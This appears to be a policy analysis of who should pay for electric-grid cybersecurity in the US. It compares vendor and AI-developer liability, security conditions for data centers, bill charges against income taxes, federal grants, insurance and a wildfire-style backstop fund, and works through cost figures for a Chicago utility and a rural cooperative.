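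The 2023 US national cybersecurity strategy proposed making software makers liable for carelessly made products, but Congress has not passed such a law. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software. But they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a utility could not use them to recover the cost of a break-in.

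Vendor liability is difficult to apply because several parties usually share the blame. The flaw at Littleton had been public for about a year, so the maker could reasonably blame the contractor who was supposed to install the update. A small company that makes pump controllers also could not pay for a regional blackout. It would be more practical for utilities to buy jointly and insist on contracts that guarantee updates for the life of the equipment and ban shared default passwords. Britain has banned such passwords on consumer devices since 2024, but not on industrial ones.

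A similar argument applies to AI developers, who profit from tools that make attacks easier and who can limit what those tools will do. But many of the autumn's attackers used cheap, openly available models, whose developers may earn nothing from downloads and may be beyond the reach of American law. A levy on the large American companies would therefore mostly charge the developers whose models are hardest for attackers to misuse, though those companies can afford to give utilities defensive tools.

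*Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) argues that the government should do more economic analysis before it regulates cybersecurity to correct market failures, as it does before it blocks a merger. Supporters of a levy should likewise be able to show which decision it would improve, and by how much.

### Data centers

A very large customer can add to the risk, because an intruder who controls a data center's demand can strain the grid. How much that customer pays depends on how the utility divides its costs. If every customer paid the same amount, a one-gigawatt data center in Chicago would pay $3.60 a year. If the utility charged by the kWh, the data center would pay about $1.3 million of the $14.2 million, because it would use about 9% of the area's electricity.

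Politicians have mostly argued about the cost of new power lines and plants. In July 2026 the White House and Congress both moved to stop data centers from shifting grid costs onto other customers, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel 2026). In September a Senate Democrat blocked a bipartisan bill on the subject, according to *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill* (Weaver 2026).

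IFP has proposed a trade that would make data centers pay for their own security without adding anything to household bills. It depends on the long wait for a connection. Dominion, for example, has requests from large customers for about 70 gigawatts, nearly three times the most its customers have ever used at once. FERC was considering a faster route for customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power, and IFP wanted it to add security conditions to that route. A data center would have to:

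- separate its office, computing and control networks
- require multi-factor authentication for suppliers who log in remotely
- tell the grid operator promptly about any break-in that could affect its demand
- have an outside party check its controls before it connects and regularly afterward

IFP made the proposal before a decision that FERC had promised by the end of June 2026. IFP argued that NERC would be too slow. NERC had promised to file its first rules for data centers by the end of 2026, but IFP did not expect any to be enforceable before 2028. The drafting team's first list of priorities also left out cybersecurity.

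The trade should appeal to data centers, since a year's delay can cost far more than a set of security controls. Its main weakness is that it covers only data centers that want the faster route. One that waits its turn, or is already connected, could do just as much damage if hijacked. The incentive also shrinks if regulators shorten the ordinary wait. The controls protect the grid from a hijacked data center but don't protect the utility's own control room, so the utility would still need its own security budget.

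### A bill charge or an income tax

Electricity bills take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. In the US government's survey of household spending, the richest fifth of households spend roughly twice as much on electricity as the poorest fifth and have roughly 15 times the income. As a share of income, a charge on each kWh is therefore about seven times as large for the poorest fifth as for the richest, and a flat charge per household is about 15 times as large. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the poorest fifth includes students and retired people who can draw on savings.

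The federal income tax works the other way. The lower-earning half of taxpayers pays about 3% of it and the top tenth about 72%. If each utility's customers were a cross-section of American taxpayers, raising the same money from them through an income tax would cost each of them this much a year:

| Taxpayers, by income | Chicago: flat charge | Chicago: income tax | Cooperative: flat charge | Cooperative: income tax |
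|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | $3.55 | $0.21 | $25 | $1.50 |
| Next 40% | $3.55 | $2.22 | $25 | $16 |
| Top tenth | $3.55 | $26 | $25 | $180 |

The difference hardly matters in Chicago, where a poor household would save a little over $3 a year, but it matters more at the cooperative. A cooperative cannot levy an income tax, though, and if Congress paid, the cost would fall on the whole country. Congress also borrows part of what it spends and raises a lot from payroll taxes, which are less progressive than the income tax, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much public funding would help poor households.

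A commission can make the bill fairer by charging per kWh. Businesses would then pay about 60% of the cost, since they use about that share of the electricity. If nine in ten Chicago customers are homes, the average home would pay about $1.60 instead of $3.55, though businesses would pass on some of their share in higher prices. A commission could also exempt poor households. If a fifth of customers paid nothing, the flat charge for the others would rise to $4.44 in Chicago and $31.25 at the cooperative. In 2024, California's commission approved a similar arrangement, a fixed monthly charge of $24.15 for most households and $6 or $12 for those on the state's discount programs.

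### Federal money and services for small utilities

The main federal program for small electric utilities is the Rural and Municipal Utility Advanced Cybersecurity Grant and Technical Assistance Program. Congress created it in 2021 and provided $250 million over five years, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. About 2,800 US utilities are not investor-owned, so the program averages about $18,000 a year for each, or roughly $1 per customer, compared with the cooperative's $25.

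The money has reached utilities slowly. The Department of Energy announced a prize competition worth almost $9 million in August 2023 and a $70 million funding round that November, and it was still notifying utilities of new awards in 2026. The association received $2 million for a program to help its members respond to incidents.

Applying is also a burden for a utility with few staff. If an application takes $10,000 worth of staff time, that is more than half of an average year's grant. A supporter of a bill to renew the program argued during debate that it would simplify the application process, according to the Congressional Record. The House passed the bill by voice vote on June 29, 2026. It would extend the program through 2030 and authorize another $250 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

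The bill still needs the Senate's approval. A version that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in August lists investor-owned utilities that sell less than 4 million MWh a year as eligible. A company of that size could serve around 170,000 homes as well as businesses. Including these utilities seems reasonable because small companies have the same difficulty spreading fixed costs as cooperatives do, but the regulator should ensure that customers, not shareholders, benefit.

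#### AI tools and reviews

A presidential order of June 2, 2026 told federal agencies to help critical infrastructure operators, including local utilities, get AI security tools. It also set up a way for operators, the government and AI companies to work together to fix flaws. The resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, began in July, according to S&P Global (2026), which gives no budget for it or for the tools. But a 20,000-member cooperative may have no staff to spare to fix the weaknesses these tools find.

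The Energy Department pays for the American Public Power Association's Cybersecurity Accelerator Program, which reviews members' office systems, operational technology and security policies and awards them gold, platinum or diamond status. A rating could help a city council that has no other way to judge its utility's security. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists a $4 million, four-year agreement between the department and the association to improve members' security, but the listing does not name this program.

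#### The end of six free assessments

While the White House promoted AI tools, CISA cut back its in-person help. In August 2026 it told regional staff to stop performing six free assessments on subjects such as ransomware, suppliers and the ability to keep running in a crisis, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Advisers had met with operators, asked them questions and helped them produce a report of recommended improvements.

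CISA said it was removing redundant assessment questionnaires and would direct operators to its general performance goals instead. Its leaders had decided the assessments were not worth their cost. They may have been right, because a questionnaire does not itself fix any vulnerabilities. But Jeff Greene, who used to lead CISA's cybersecurity division, said the assessments measured an organization's current security, while the goals helped it decide what to focus on.

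If a private consultant charged $20,000 for a similar review, it would cost half a cent per customer in Chicago and $1 per member at the cooperative. The cooperative could afford that, but it would have to know that it needed the review. In *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, Healey (2026) argues that something better must replace the free assessments.

CISA may have less to offer. It has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. The administration has also turned to donated help from industry, starting with water systems in Texas. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, describes its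 extension to South Carolina. Donated help costs taxpayers little, but a company can stop giving it and may hope to sell its products to the utilities it helps.

#### The information-sharing law

The cheapest federal support is a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with one another and the government. A utility that reports an intrusion takes a legal risk mostly for the benefit of others, and the law reduces that risk at almost no cost to taxpayers. But it also limits what people can claim if a company shares their data improperly.

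The protections lapsed in October 2025, and small utilities that had no lawyers had to work out for themselves how to share information safely (Axios, *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats*, 2025). Congress has since restored the protections, but only until December 11, 2026. Electric utilities and banks want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Repeated short extensions discourage small utilities from setting up sharing arrangements that may lose their protection within weeks.

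### Insurance and a government backstop

Insurance spreads the cost of an attack over many companies and years, and can encourage better security. Rosson and colleagues worked out how such insurance might operate for power companies. They set the starting premium at 8% of the loss the insurer covers, a rate taken from the early days of airline insurance. The company earns a percentage discount equal to half the chance that an attack fails.

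In one example, a company with a $10 million policy pays the first 10% of a loss (the deductible) and 20% of the rest (the coinsurance), which leaves $7.2 million for the insurer and a starting premium of $576,000. If 44% of attacks would succeed, a 28% discount lowers the premium to $415,000. Cutting that chance to 5% through better security lowers the premium to $302,000, saving the company about $112,000 a year. The $2.8 million it would still have to pay after an attack also gives it a reason to be careful. Rosson and colleagues expect insurers to become a kind of regulator by refusing to cover companies that lack basic protections.

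The 8% rate is high. Even if a large utility had a 1.6% yearly chance of an attack that causes an outage, the top of the plausible range, the insurer would expect to pay about $115,000 a year on this policy. The insurer might also pay for break-ins that cause no outage, which are more common. The utility would normally recover the premium from customers, but the policy would mostly cover the company's own costs and would not pay for customers' spoiled food or lost wages.

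Insurance also gives the least protection against the attackers who pose the largest threat. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The exclusion might well apply to a state-backed attack that caused a long regional blackout. Proving who was responsible can take years, though, and courts may read an exclusion narrowly. Insurers cited a war exclusion when they refused to pay the drug maker Merck for losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia. New Jersey courts ruled against the insurers because the exclusion was meant for armed conflict. Insurers have since written clearer exclusions, so a utility attacked by a foreign state today is less likely to win such a case.

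A government backstop would cover losses too large for insurers. The United States already has one for terrorism. Each insurer pays losses up to a deductible, and the Treasury then pays 80% of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion a year. The program can apply to cyber policies, but only if the government certifies an attack as terrorism meant to coerce the public or influence policy, and it does not pay for losses that a policy excludes. Supporters of a cyber backstop argue that private insurers will never cover a catastrophe that could hit thousands of customers on the same day. Critics argue that free protection from the worst losses makes companies less careful, and that the Treasury might pay insurers while most households got nothing.

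California's wildfire fund shows one way to limit the first problem. The state set it up in 2019 with about $21 billion, half from customers and half from the utilities' shareholders. A utility can draw on the fund to pay wildfire claims, but if the regulator finds that it acted imprudently, it has to repay the money up to a limit. A similar fund for cyberattacks could pay for emergency repairs and help for households, and charge a utility more if it had ignored known flaws. Utilities that paid into it would also have a reason to complain about other members' poor security. But it would start with much less evidence than the wildfire fund, because no one has a reliable estimate of the losses it would have to cover.

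### Affordability pressure in late 2026

Commissions are considering security budgets at a bad time for any increase, because electricity bills have risen faster than inflation in many parts of the country. After the November elections, NARUC president Ann Rendahl told other regulators that customers and newly elected leaders were "questioning our foundational regulatory approaches" (Howland 2026, *Inside the 'pressure cooker'*).

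Public money for the grid has gone mainly to capacity rather than security. In September the Energy Department announced almost $2 billion for 31 projects to get more power through the existing grid (Levy and Daly, 2026, *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*). One grant to PPL, an investor-owned utility in Pennsylvania, is worth $71.5 million, more than the security program for small utilities has averaged per year nationwide.

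A commission under pressure should test the security budget as strictly as any other and keep the measures that pass. Cutting security may appeal because nobody will notice for years, but in Chicago it would save the average home no more than about $3.60 a year and do almost nothing to calm an angry public meeting. That small saving doesn't justify exempting security from scrutiny, because a bill is made up of many small items and a utility could make the same argument for each of them.

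The cooperative's board has a harder choice, because its members elect it and $25 is enough for them to notice. It could wait for a grant, but Congress may not provide one. Or ten similar cooperatives could share one monitoring team. If that cost $1 million a year and protected them equally well, each member would pay $5 a year. The protection is worth about $7 to each member, so it would be worth buying without public money.
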